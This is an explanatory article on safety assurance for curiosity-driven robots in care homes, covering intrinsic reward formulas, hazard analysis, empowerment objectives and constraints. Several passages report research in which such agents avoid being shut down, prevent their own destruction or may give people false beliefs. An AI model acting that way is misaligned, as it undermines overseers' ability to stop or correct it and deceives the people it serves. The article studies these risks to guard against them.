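# Safety assurance for intrinsically motivated robots near people: safeguards, human oversight and testing before deployment

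## What an intrinsically motivated robot is, and what has to be decided about it

An intrinsically motivated robot chooses what to do, at least part of the time, using signals it computes from its own experience, such as how new a sight is, how wrong a prediction was, or how much a skill has improved. The term comes from psychology. In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) contrast a student who does mathematics homework because it is interesting with a classmate who does it for the grade. In robotics the usual aim is open-ended learning, in which the robot sets its own goals and keeps learning without a fixed task.

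Anyone who wants to put such a robot near people has to decide whether it is safe enough for a stated use, and what evidence would show that. With most machines, the designer can start from a description of what the machine will do. Here the designer knows how the robot learns and what its body can do, but not which behaviours it will end up with. Much of the evidence on such robots also comes from simulators, so the decision depends partly on how much a simulated trial can establish about a real room with people in it.

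The worked examples use one invented robot, which has a wheeled base and a single arm. It works in the day room of a care home, where it does small jobs on request and explores when it has no task. Its arm has an effective mass of 10 kg (roughly, the mass a person would feel behind a blow from the arm) and moves at up to 1.0 m/s. After a stop signal, the robot takes 0.1 s to start braking and another 0.3 s to stop. At full speed, the arm travels 0.10 m before braking starts and 0.15 m while braking, so it stops 0.4 s and 0.25 m after the signal.

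### Learning from reward

Most intrinsically motivated robots use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each moment the robot is in a state *s*, meaning the condition of its body and surroundings. It takes an action *a*, arrives in a new state *s′*, and receives a number *r*, the reward. The policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

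r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes an extrinsic reward for a task, such as one point each time a cup reaches the right table. An intrinsic reward depends on the robot's own history of observations and, as Aubret and colleagues stress, must not rely on prior knowledge of what those observations mean. This condition makes the method general. It also means that, for the reward, a resident's hand and the hem of a curtain differ only in the sensor readings they produce. Engineers often add the two kinds of reward together, r = αr_int + βr_ext, with weights α and β. When the care-home robot has no task, the extrinsic part is zero and only the intrinsic part guides its behaviour.

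### The main intrinsic rewards

*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) describes three classes of intrinsic motivation, based on novelty, surprise and competence. Skill discovery and empowerment are closely related to competence-based motivation. The boundaries between these classes are not settled, and Aubret and colleagues say they know of no universally accepted definition of novelty.

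A novelty reward is high for states the robot has rarely met. If ρ(s′) is the estimated share of past experience that looked like s′, one common form is

r = −log₂ ρ(s′).

Suppose half of the robot's stored observations show the day-room window and one in a thousand shows the inside of an open drawer. The robot then receives a reward of 1 bit for looking at the window again and about 10 bits for looking into the drawer. Since a camera almost never produces the same image twice, many methods estimate rarity from the distance between a new observation and its nearest neighbours in memory.

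Surprise is easy to confuse with novelty. *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018) separates the two: novelty concerns new information, surprise a prediction that turned out wrong. The robot keeps a model that predicts the next state, ŝ′, and the reward is the squared error of that prediction:

r = ‖s′ − ŝ′‖².

If the model predicts that a pushed ball will roll 0.2 m and the ball rolls 0.5 m, the reward is the squared error, 0.09. The robot can therefore earn more reward from a familiar object that surprises it than from a new one that behaves exactly as predicted. Pure noise is a problem for this reward because it stays unpredictable however long the robot watches. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes a variant called learning progress, which rewards the fall in prediction error after the model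 updates and so gives no reward for noise.

A competence reward pays for getting better at doing something. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, an experiment with human adults, describes computational models that estimate the probability of reaching a goal and generate motivation when that probability is low or while it is rising. For a goal *g*, the rising version is

r = p_after(g) − p_before(g).

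If practice lifts the robot's success rate at picking up a spoon from 20% to 35%, the reward is 0.15. Once the rate levels off, whether at 100% or 0%, the reward falls to zero and another goal becomes more attractive. Working systems tend to combine several measures. *tinyDSM* (2026), a framework for very small robots, scores each skill as novelty × progress × difficulty.

Skill discovery means learning a set of distinct behaviours from an intrinsic reward, without a reward for any particular task. The usual tool is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the method of *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), the robot receives a randomly drawn skill label *z* and acts on it, while a second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the label from the states the robot visits. The reward is

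r = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z),

where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the true label and p the probability of drawing it. With 100 equally likely skills, a certain and correct guess earns log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and a guess at chance level earns nothing. So the robot learns behaviours that an observer could tell apart: circling left, say, and reaching low. The full objective also favours skills that act as randomly as possible while remaining distinguishable.

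Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later sense:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s).

Here I is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, and the maximum runs over all ways of choosing actions in state s. In Belikov's example, four moves from the central cell of a grid lead to four different cells, so the empowerment there is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If an arm is wedged under a table and no command moves it, its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Empowerment depends on the situation and the actions available in it, so a robot with this reward learns to seek situations that leave it many distinguishable options. Its reward falls when someone holds its arm still.

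The number of steps over which one measures empowerment also matters. Belikov constructs a small world in which the robot makes two binary choices and then sees only whether they differed. Neither choice alone has a visible one-step effect, so a one-step measure would give the robot zero empowerment, even though the two choices together carry 1 bit.

### Why researchers want such robots

Intrinsically motivated robots are attractive because they acquire skills nobody specified. Writing a reward for each skill is slow, expert work. For a walking robot, it means balancing terms for speed, stability, energy and smoothness, then repeating the process for the next gait. Learning from demonstrations also takes work, since someone must record data for every behaviour. In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with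 100 skills in simulation and ran the learned skills on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. They did not have to describe 100 gaits, but they did write penalties by hand for things like collisions and high torque.

Baldassarre and colleagues offer a clear way to state what the learning is for. They divide the robot's life into two phases. In the intrinsic phase it explores freely. In the extrinsic phase it faces tasks drawn at random from the same environment, representing anything a user might ask for there. Good exploration is exploration that prepares the robot for those tasks, so the quantity to maximise is

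average over goals g drawn from τ of R(g),

where τ is the distribution of possible goals in that environment and R(g) is the robot's performance on goal g. For the care-home robot, the intrinsic phase might be an afternoon of handling cushions and cups, and the extrinsic phase a request to bring one particular cup.

There is decent evidence, at least in simulators, that free exploration helps in this way. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards. Each reward guided the collection of experience for a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of actions, and the model was then tested on tasks. In a suite of simulated body-control tasks, many of the rewards matched an agent trained directly on the task. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, the best reward reached 51% of the directly trained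 agent's performance before any task practice. After 500,000 steps of practice, the leading method scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. Exploration reduced only the task practice needed, since the leading agent had already explored for 5 million steps. No single reward was best in every test.

The average measures performance on the later tasks but, as written, does not count what the robot breaks or whom it frightens while exploring. The division into phases is also a simplification, as Baldassarre and colleagues say, because in practice the phases mix. In a laboratory the robot can explore freely in an empty room, but the care-home robot explores between requests, with residents sitting a metre or two away.

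### Hazard, risk and safety assurance

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a moving arm or a cup of hot tea in a gripper. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The moving arm is the same hazard in an empty day room at midnight as in a full one at teatime, but the risk is much lower when the room is empty.

Residual risk is the potential for harm that remains after designers have applied all their safeguards. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) trace the idea through the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and the European Union's AI Act. Both call for a judgement on whether the residual risk is tolerable, but neither fully specifies what would make it tolerable. Van Lier and colleagues argue that, besides likelihood and severity, the judgement should consider how many people are exposed,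 how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm can be undone. This changes the judgement in a care home, where a knock that would bruise a warehouse worker may break a resident's hip.

Safety assurance means gathering and checking evidence that the residual risk is acceptable for a stated use. It usually produces a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for that use. The operating envelope defines the use precisely by listing the places, people, objects, speeds and tasks the robot is approved for. For the invented robot, it might cover this one day room, its residents and trained staff, cups and cushions but not kettles, and arm speeds up to 1.0 m/s.

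### Why the usual first step fails

Safety work on a machine normally begins with a list of what the machine will do. An arm that moves boxes from a belt to a pallet has only a few motions, and an engineer can consider what could go wrong with each. All the later work, from choosing guards to planning tests, depends on that list.

Nobody can fully specify in advance what an intrinsically motivated robot will do. Van Lier and colleagues explain why by separating rules that fix the content of a system's behaviour from general heuristics that fix only its form. A rule such as "Go to the pallet and release the box" states the action, while a heuristic such as "Do whatever improves your predictions" leaves open which objects the robot will handle, and how. They add that the difficulty remains even when people assign the robot its tasks. The purpose narrows the settings in which it operates, but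 the designers still cannot fully anticipate what it will learn there.

Engineers choose the reward for an intrinsically motivated robot, but they cannot work out from it everything the robot will learn to do. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that an engineered signal still defines what counts as progress in such systems, and the formulas above give some idea of a robot's tendencies. Cui and colleagues found out what their reward produced by watching the robot, even though the reward worked exactly as its formula specified. When one discriminator saw the robot's full motion data, the reward rose faster than in any other version, but most of the resulting skills consisted of standing still in different poses. This version's skills covered 22.2% of the measured range of motion, against 58.7% when three discriminators each saw a different part of the data.

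Most open-ended learning robots have trained in simplified laboratories, where there is a limited amount to discover. In unstructured real settings, Baldassarre and colleagues write, the amount a robot could learn is potentially unbounded, and their examples of where that might lead include searching a personal bag and entering a forbidden room. Van Lier and colleagues call it risky to rely even on simulations of many scenarios, because nobody knows how probable the scenarios are. A simulator can show that a behaviour is possible, but estimating how likely it is in a particular day room requires knowing how the room, its objects and its residents behave.

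Designers can still know the robot's limits. Van Lier and colleagues compare this to living alongside animals: we cannot foresee their individual acts, but we can infer a good deal about what they can and cannot do from their bodies, past learning and surroundings. However the care-home robot handles a cushion, its arm will not exceed 1.0 m/s or reach beyond its own length, provided those limits hold. Designers can therefore start the analysis with the reach, speed, force and objects available to the robot, and ask what harm any use of them could do.

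### Three forms of deployment

How far that approach carries depends on whether the robot goes on learning once it is among people.

A frozen policy no longer changes after deployment. The robot may have learned it through years of curiosity-driven training in simulation, but in the day room it only carries out what it has learned. This case is the most familiar to testers because the policy they test is the one that will be used, and the results stay relevant as long as the robot and its setting stay the same. Most existing demonstrations on hardware use frozen policies. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot's skills entirely in simulation and ran them on the real machine with no further training. They also warn that intrinsic rewards alone give no feedback on whether a behaviour is safe, stable or physically feasible, and that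 most research on skill discovery has stayed in simulation.

The main doubt about a frozen policy is the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how a robot behaves in a simulator and in the world. Cui and colleagues prepared for it by randomising friction, masses, motor strength and delays during training, and reported reliable behaviour on the real robot. That is good evidence about walking, but little evidence about an arm beside a person in an armchair, because no friction setting captures how the person moves. In the demonstration by Cathomen and colleagues, an operator also commanded each skill by hand. The care-home robot would pick its own, so its testers would have to examine how it chooses skills as well as the skills themselves, their combinations and the transitions between them.

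A continuing learner is a robot whose policy keeps changing after deployment. *tinyDSM* seeks continuous development without stagnation, and a robot that can respond when a skill gets worse. Such a robot can learn within fixed bounds that its learning cannot change. Designers define a safe set, the states of the robot and its surroundings that they consider acceptable. A separate component, the safety filter (also called a shield), checks each commanded motion and changes or stops any that could lead outside the safe set. The filter may trigger a protective stop, which is automatic, unlike a stop pressed by a person.

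With this arrangement, the safety case depends mostly on the bounds rather than the policy. A tester no longer has to know what the robot will learn, but does have to show that the bounds hold against any command a policy might issue, however absurd, and that any behaviour within them is safe enough for the people in the room. Simulation helps find absurd commands, but it cannot confirm that the real arm stops in 0.15 m with worn brakes and a full cup in the gripper. If that figure is wrong, so is every distance the filter calculates from it. Behaviour can also stay within sound bounds and still be unwelcome, as when a robot keeps parking itself, slowly and gently, in front of the same resident.

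The remaining possibility is a robot that keeps learning and has no fixed bounds, so that only its policy prevents it from harming residents. If the care-home robot passes a month of trials and then spends a week learning, the trial results apply to a policy it no longer has. To approve it, an assessor would need evidence that the learning process could not produce an unacceptably dangerous policy from any experience the day room might offer. Because the range of things to learn there is potentially unbounded, it is hard to see how any finite programme of tests, simulated or real, could supply that evidence.

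## Listing the ways the robot's own drive could lead to harm

A hazard analysis for the care-home robot can start from its reward, since the robot has no list of tasks. Designers know the formula that scores the robot's experience, so they can walk round the day room and work out which objects, places and people would score highly. For each one, they ask what the arm could reach from there, who sits nearby, and what could go wrong at any speed up to 1.0 m/s. The resulting list gives the later safeguards specific hazards to guard against, but it will have gaps, because a learner can find ways of earning reward that nobody thought of, like the four-legged robot that learned to stand still in different poses.

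### Novelty: closed, fragile and private things

A robot driven by a novelty reward can cause harm without malfunctioning. The reward favours whatever the robot has rarely observed, and people tend to keep such things shut away. The inside of a handbag and the bathroom behind a closed door score highly for the same reason as the open drawer, which earned about 10 bits in the earlier example. Baldassarre and colleagues also describe a robot that breaks fragile objects while handling them. Breaking an object can even increase the reward, since a vase in pieces gives the camera new views.

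The more the robot observes a person or object, the less reward it gets from doing so. But new people and objects keep arriving in a care home, such as visitors, new residents, parcels and replacement walking frames. The reward is highest at the first encounter, when staff have had the least chance to prepare.

### Surprise: people as noisy televisions

A surprise reward is high wherever the robot's predictions fail, and they often fail around people. The noisy TV problem is a simpler version of this difficulty. A television showing random static produces a large prediction error in every frame, so a robot with this reward can keep watching indefinitely. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Schmidhuber's work in 1991. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by putting a TV in a simulated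 maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the maze's reward consistently.

A curiosity-driven agent that gets stuck watching a television in a maze only wastes time, but a robot in a day room may fixate on a person in the same way. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* also points out that the source need not be truly random, because a weak model or a partial view has the same effect. A resident with dementia who gets up, turns round and sits down again may have a good reason that the robot cannot see. The robot's prediction fails each time, so it earns reward by staying close.

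One remedy is to predict only what is relevant to the robot. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) aims to capture what the agent can control and what can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by another agent, and to ignore everything else, such as leaves whose movement is unpredictable but makes no difference to the agent. This does not exclude people, because a resident can push the robot and react to it. The remedy also fails when the agent holds a remote control for the TV, because its own action then sets off the noise. A resident who startles whenever the robot's arm moves presents much the same problem.

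Rewarding learning progress, the fall in prediction error, goes further. In 2017 the researchers behind the leaves example knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, do it with two networks: one predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how large the error would have been before the latest update. The reward is

r = expected log error before the update − log error after it.

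If the squared error on a swinging door falls from 0.09 to 0.03, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the error on a flickering screen is 0.09 both times, the reward is zero.

Hou and colleagues tested the method in several simulated environments. In one, a small car explored a hilly track, and the researchers counted how many combinations of position and speed it reached. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers. Their agent covered 76.5% of the possible states without this noise and 67.0% with it, a relative fall of 12.4%. Six other methods lost between 33% and 86%, although four of them covered more states than the new method when there was no noise.

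In tests like these, noise is easy to distinguish from everything else. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which rewards improvement in prediction in a related way, uses a 30-by-30 grid in which half the cells give fixed observations and the other half give new random ones on every visit. People's behavior is harder to sort into predictable and random. A resident's reactions to a touch on the sleeve may be quite regular, and a robot rewarded for learning this pattern has a reason to keep touching her sleeve until its predictions stop improving, after which it can move on to the next resident. Rewarding learning progress therefore removes the robot's attraction to pure noise, but it leaves, and may strengthen, its attraction to people whose reactions are difficult but possible to learn.

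### Competence: repetition and force

A robot gets competence rewards by improving at a task, which takes practice. In the earlier example, where its success rate at picking up a spoon rose from 20% to 35%, distinguishing the improvement from luck at two standard errors takes about 70 attempts before the improvement and another 70 after it. Those 140 attempts are merely tedious when the spoon is on an empty table, but if the robot is practicing with a blanket that lies across someone's knees, each attempt could pull on the person.

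The reward also depends only on whether the robot reached its goal, not on how it did so. If a stiff drawer opens more often when the robot pulls harder, pulling harder earns more reward. The same holds when the robot pulls a cup from somebody's hand. Skill discovery similarly favours obvious effects, because a toppled chair, for example, helps the discriminator guess which skill the robot was using. These are inferences from the formulas, not experimental findings, but they are strong enough to belong on a hazard list.

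### Empowerment: whose options stay open

Researchers have proposed empowerment both as a drive for robots and as a protection for people near them. A robot that maximises its own empowerment seeks out options but does not have to use them. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent near a cliff. The agent may choose to stand where it could jump, but it will not jump if it would break in the fall or face a long climb back. If its movements are unreliable, it stands a little further from the edge.

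The same calculation produces something like self-preservation. A broken or switched-off robot has zero empowerment, like the arm wedged under the table, so no separate penalty for damage is needed. Salge and Polani describe an experiment in which a physical robot followed a person while trying to maintain its empowerment. It kept away from walls and avoided a narrow passage that would have restricted its movement.

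People lower a robot's empowerment by getting in its way and by making the results of its actions harder to predict. Salge and Polani simulated a robot that shut down whenever it came within a set distance of a person. Its empowerment was zero inside that distance, so it had a reason to stay outside. This is relevant to whether a robot that learns would come to avoid being stopped. A robot with only this drive is likely to drift away from people. To keep its options open, it may also wait on the clearest piece of floor in the room, which in a care home is often the route to the toilet.

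Salge and Polani therefore propose that the robot should also act to keep the person's empowerment high:

E_human(s) = max I(A_human; S′_human | s).

The person's empowerment is defined in the same way as the robot's own, but uses the person's actions and what the person will later sense. In one simulation, a laser that was harmless to the robot blocked a person's way. The best position for the robot was in the beam, where its body let the person pass, but only when the person was near enough to use the gap. Positions right beside the person scored badly because the robot would be an obstacle. Transfer empowerment measures how much the person's actions influence what the robot senses. It is meant to keep the robot responsive and stop it from drifting away.

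How well this protects anyone depends on how the robot weighs the measures. Suppose the care-home robot can wait either in the middle of the room, where it has 8 possible next positions (3 bits) but leaves a resident only 2 (1 bit), or in an alcove, where each of them has 4 (2 bits). If it counts only its own empowerment, it waits in the middle. If it adds the two figures, both places score 4 bits. If it counts the resident's bits double, the alcove scores 6 and the middle 5, so it waits in the alcove. Salge and Polani leave the weights open. They note that putting the person strictly first would in practice override the other measures, since some small gain for the person is nearly always available.

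The proposal also needs a model of what the person can do and perceive. A model that assumes everyone can step sideways overestimates the options of a resident with a walking frame. The calculation usually covers only a short time ahead. Opening the garden door on an icy morning raises a resident's empowerment for the next few seconds, even if the resident later slips on the path.

### Helping one person at another's expense

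A day room holds many people, and more options for one can mean fewer for another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulation. A user, a bystander and an assistant shared a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walked towards their own goals. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it, and its training ignored the bystander's empowerment. The researchers measured the bystander's empowerment over three steps and compared it with the level under an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. The figures are the percentages of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

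| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Giving the assistant more abilities did not always lead to more harm. When it could freeze the bystander, the result depended almost entirely on its objective. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The empowerment-maximising assistant already assumed that the bystander moved randomly, so it had less reason to interfere.

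These percentages come from tiny grids with very simple simulated people, so they can't be used to estimate the risk in a care home. How the harm arose is more useful. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander shut in a corner because letting it out never helped the user. Similarly, a robot in a day room could park in front of an armchair, or leave a tea trolley in the way of someone it isn't serving.

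Yang and colleagues also added the bystander's empowerment to the objective with equal weight. In the 106 layouts where the earlier assistant had disempowered the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user did significantly worse at reaching goals.

In a plain sum, a large gain for one person can still cancel another person's loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, offer an alternative. They begin by changing what counts as power. For every goal a person might have, they estimate the chance *C* that the person would attain it, with a discount for delay, and combine these chances:

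I = log₂ Σ C^ζ.

The sum runs over all possible goals, and setting ζ above 1 favours goals the person can attain reliably. A resident who can certainly reach any one of four places has 2 bits of power. They then combine people:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI).

This sum is taken over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to whoever has least. With ξ = 1, two residents with 2 bits each give P = 1. If the robot's help leaves one with 4 bits and the other with none, their total is still 4 bits, but P falls to about −0.09. With ξ = 3, if one resident loses her only bit, no gain to seven other people who each start with 1 bit could make up for it.

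Heitzig and Potham work out how a robot with this objective would behave in small theoretical cases. The robot sometimes asks for confirmation, because a person may give an order by mistake. With a 10% error rate and only slight discounting, it asks once before obeying. It usually lets people pause it but tends to prevent its own destruction. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if true ones would reduce what they could attain. Heitzig and Potham have yet to test the objective with real people and call for independent attempts to break it.

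Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment can favour influence over things that matter to none of the person's goals. For example, a panel that sets a lamp to any of 1,000 colours gives a resident about 10 bits of empowerment, while a door she can open or leave shut gives her 1 bit, even if she needs the door. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any measure they study, including Heitzig and Potham's, is a safe objective by itself. "Resident unable to get past" therefore stays on the hazard list, whichever version of empowerment the robot uses.

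### What thorough exploration eventually does

A more general worry is that any sufficiently thorough explorer will eventually do everything it can do. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a version of this for asymptotically optimal agents. In every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, the expected reward of such an agent approaches the best it can still achieve from wherever it has ended up. The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to near-maximal reward forever.

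Under these assumptions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with any fixed chance of success. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated.

The proof rests on a lemma that such an agent must try everything. Suppose it gives up on some course of action after *n* attempts. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever. A computer could simulate that world, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in it too, and giving up would mean missing the reward. The agent therefore keeps trying, without end. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of causing the event, the chance that the event has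 still not happened after *n* separate attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which shrinks towards zero. Nothing in the argument requires the agent to be the victim. The event could be a resident's broken hip.

The care-home robot does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because its learner considers a narrow range of possible worlds and it will run for years rather than forever. Some capable agents also stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe an idealised agent that can take a sure reward of 0.5 per step or test an action that might yield a reward of 1 per step from some unknown step onwards. At the start, a test raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed test at step 100, another test is worth at most about 0.46, less than the sure 0.5, so the agent stops testing. But even with a frozen policy, a robot can repeat a dangerous action it has already learned.

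Bounded exploration fits the theorem's other outcome, in which the agent is "incapacitated". If the arm cannot reach the kettle, the robot cannot scald anyone with it, and this is a restriction its designers intended. For harms that remain possible within the bounds, the risk accumulates for any robot that keeps trying things, whether or not it is asymptotically optimal. If the robot once a day does something with a 1-in-1,000 chance of tipping hot tea over someone, the chance of at least one spill in 1,000 days is 63%. A simulator can help estimate that 1-in-1,000 chance only if its cups, tables and people behave like real ones.

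Cohen and colleagues also criticise the common assumption in reinforcement learning that an agent can get from any state to any other, which would make every mistake recoverable. A simulator with a reset button satisfies this assumption by design. They propose leaving exploration to a trusted mentor, perhaps a human, but warn that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger.

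Restricting the robot's exploration also restricts what it can discover. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe this as a tension between creativity and control. The designer of an open-ended system has only indirect influence over what it produces, much like the regulator of an economy. In the case of the care-home robot, the designer wants useful and harmless skills, the reward measures novelty, and the policy may learn to pursue something else that happened to accompany novelty during training. Harm can arise wherever these three differ.

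Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search can find good behaviours without ever trying a catastrophic one. They suggest testing this by trying to discover as many different policies as possible without ever running one that hits a wall. They offer few confident recommendations, but one of their proposed experiments would be useful for hazard analysis. Researchers would let a system learn for a while, copy it, and continue training the copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. If ten simulated copies of the care-home robot find ten different uses for a walking stick, a hazard list based on one copy is too short. Agreement among the copies would be weaker evidence that the list is complete, since they would all share the simulator's mistakes.

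The list also goes out of date if the robot keeps learning. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that constraints suited to an earlier stage may stop working as an open-ended system develops. Staff who found the robot harmless when it could only push cups need to reassess it once it can open lids.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

Some hazards have little to do with a robot's speed, force or reach. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose robots into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors. Contextual hazards include ordinary collisions, which engineers can describe as a set of physical states to avoid. They also include failures of "semantic safety", such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy or leaving a blanket on a space heater. Nobody can list all the semantic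 failures in advance, and the harm may come long after the action.

In a care home, a robot can cause harm while exploring even if every movement is slow and gentle. Two cups of tea may look identical to the robot when one contains a thickener for a resident who has trouble swallowing. If the robot swaps them, that resident may choke. If it moves a walking frame two metres away, the owner may fall when trying to stand up. A filter that checks only positions and speeds would allow both actions.

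In this taxonomy, misalignment means behaviour that violates people's values even when the user's intentions are good. Sinha and colleagues' examples include a robot that picks up a bag of crisps as asked but crushes it, one that makes an offensive gesture, and one that makes people feel unsafe because they cannot tell what it will do next. An exploring robot is especially likely to cause this last problem, because it often has no purpose that an onlooker could guess.

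Adversarial actors misuse the robot or attack its software and data. Rewarding the robot for surprise gives them another easy method, since a visitor may be able to draw it across the room by waving unpredictably. The taxonomy also covers privacy, citing a robot vacuum cleaner that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020. A reward for novelty could lead a robot to take its camera into a bathroom even without an attacker.

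Sinha and colleagues define a generalist robot as one that receives task instructions, so their scheme does not fully cover the hours when the care-home robot has no instructions. Their examples of misalignment often depend on what the user meant. During free exploration the robot has no request to interpret, so the designers have to supply the expectations themselves.

### A hazard table for the care-home robot

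The entries below assume frail residents and a robot with no constraints yet on its reward or learning. The severity and reversibility ratings are judgements about the worst reasonably likely outcome. The table omits likelihood because designers could estimate it only after observing this particular room, including where people leave their tea and how often they get up.

| Trigger | Harm | Who is exposed | Severity | Reversibility |
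|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty: a closed handbag within reach | Loss of privacy; damaged belongings | The bag's owner | Low to moderate | Belongings often replaceable; privacy not |
| Novelty: a full cup or a glass ornament | Scald or cut | Anyone sitting nearby | High | Partial; may scar |
| Novelty: the door of an occupied bathroom | Indignity; fright leading to a fall | The occupant | Moderate; high with a fall | Poor after a fracture |
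| Surprise or learning progress: a resident who reacts to the arm | Repeated startling; distress; a blow to the hand or face | Residents with dementia above all | Moderate to high | Distress may outlast the event |
| Competence: practice on an object someone is holding | Torn skin; injured fingers | Residents with fragile skin or a weak grip | High | Slow healing |
| Empowerment: clear floor beside a doorway | Blocked route; a fall while stepping round the robot | Residents with walking frames; staff in an emergency | High | Poor after a fracture |
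| Helping one resident: moving a walking frame out of the way | A fall when its owner stands up later | Residents who made no request | High | Poor after a fracture |
| Any of these rewards: swapping two similar cups | Choking or an allergic reaction | Residents with swallowing difficulties or allergies | Very high | Possibly fatal |

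## Building safety limits into the drive and the learning

The hazards in that table arise when a robot pursues its reward without limits. Designers can remove some of them before adding any separate safeguard, either by changing the reward or by constraining the learning algorithm to exclude some of the actions that would be rewarded. Changing the reward is much weaker because it only makes a dangerous action less rewarding, whereas a constraint requires the robot to learn to avoid the action however much reward it would bring. The strictest algorithms try to prevent the robot from taking the action even once during learning.

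### Giving curiosity a direction

The mildest approach keeps the robot curious but directs its curiosity towards something useful. A novelty reward does not by itself favour a teacup over a handbag, so Baldassarre and colleagues propose a "purpose framework" to make the robot favour the cup. A purpose is what a designer or user wants from the robot, in that person's own terms, such as "used cups back on the trolley". A desire is the robot's internal version of a purpose. The framework calls a desire a need if the designer wires it in, as with keeping the battery charged, and a mission if the robot learns it from a user. A goal is the specific situation that satisfies the desire in a given place, such as having four particular blue cups on a particular steel trolley. When the robot moves to another room, it keeps the same desire but has to work out new goals.

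The person and the robot perceive the room differently, so their ideas of success can come apart. Let S_H be the set of physical states that satisfy the person's purpose and S_R the set that satisfies the robot's desire. The two are fully aligned when

S_H = S_R

in every room where the robot works. Suppose the staff want each walking frame beside its owner's chair, but the robot has learned from a few examples to want each frame beside a chair. In a day room with 12 chairs, the robot accepts 12 places for a frame and the staff accept one. The robot's own scores would never expose the mistake, because it gets full marks for all 12.

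Baldassarre and colleagues also imagine a user who wants the robot to visit someone during the day. The robot learns to do this but also visits her at night while she is asleep, because nothing in its mission counts against it. The user then adds a utility of −10 for a night visit and up to 1 for recharging at night, so a night on which the robot does both can score −9. The example shows that users add prohibitions to such a list after seeing the robot do something unwanted. That may be good enough for unwanted visits, but it is a poor way to discover that a robot can scald someone.

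Simply adding up the robot's utilities is also a problem, because eleven small successes worth 1 each outweigh one forbidden visit. For safety, the framework therefore allows a strict hierarchy, in which the robot must fully satisfy "do not hurt people" before any other desire can influence it. This removes the trade-off, provided the robot can tell when it is about to hurt someone. The framework is theoretical, and Baldassarre and colleagues report no experiments with it.

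Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, have since built a working version of one part, the step from a spoken instruction to a robot's motivation. One language model questions the user until the user confirms that it has understood. Another splits the agreed purpose into missions and gives each a weight. A third writes a drive for each mission, meaning a formula that equals zero when the mission is complete and grows as the situation moves away from that. For "red apple on the right side of the table", with the middle at *x* = 0.5, the drive was

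D = max(0, 0.5 − x).

An apple at 0.2 gives a drive of 0.3, and an apple at 0.6 gives a drive of zero. The robot still discovers for itself how to reduce the drive.

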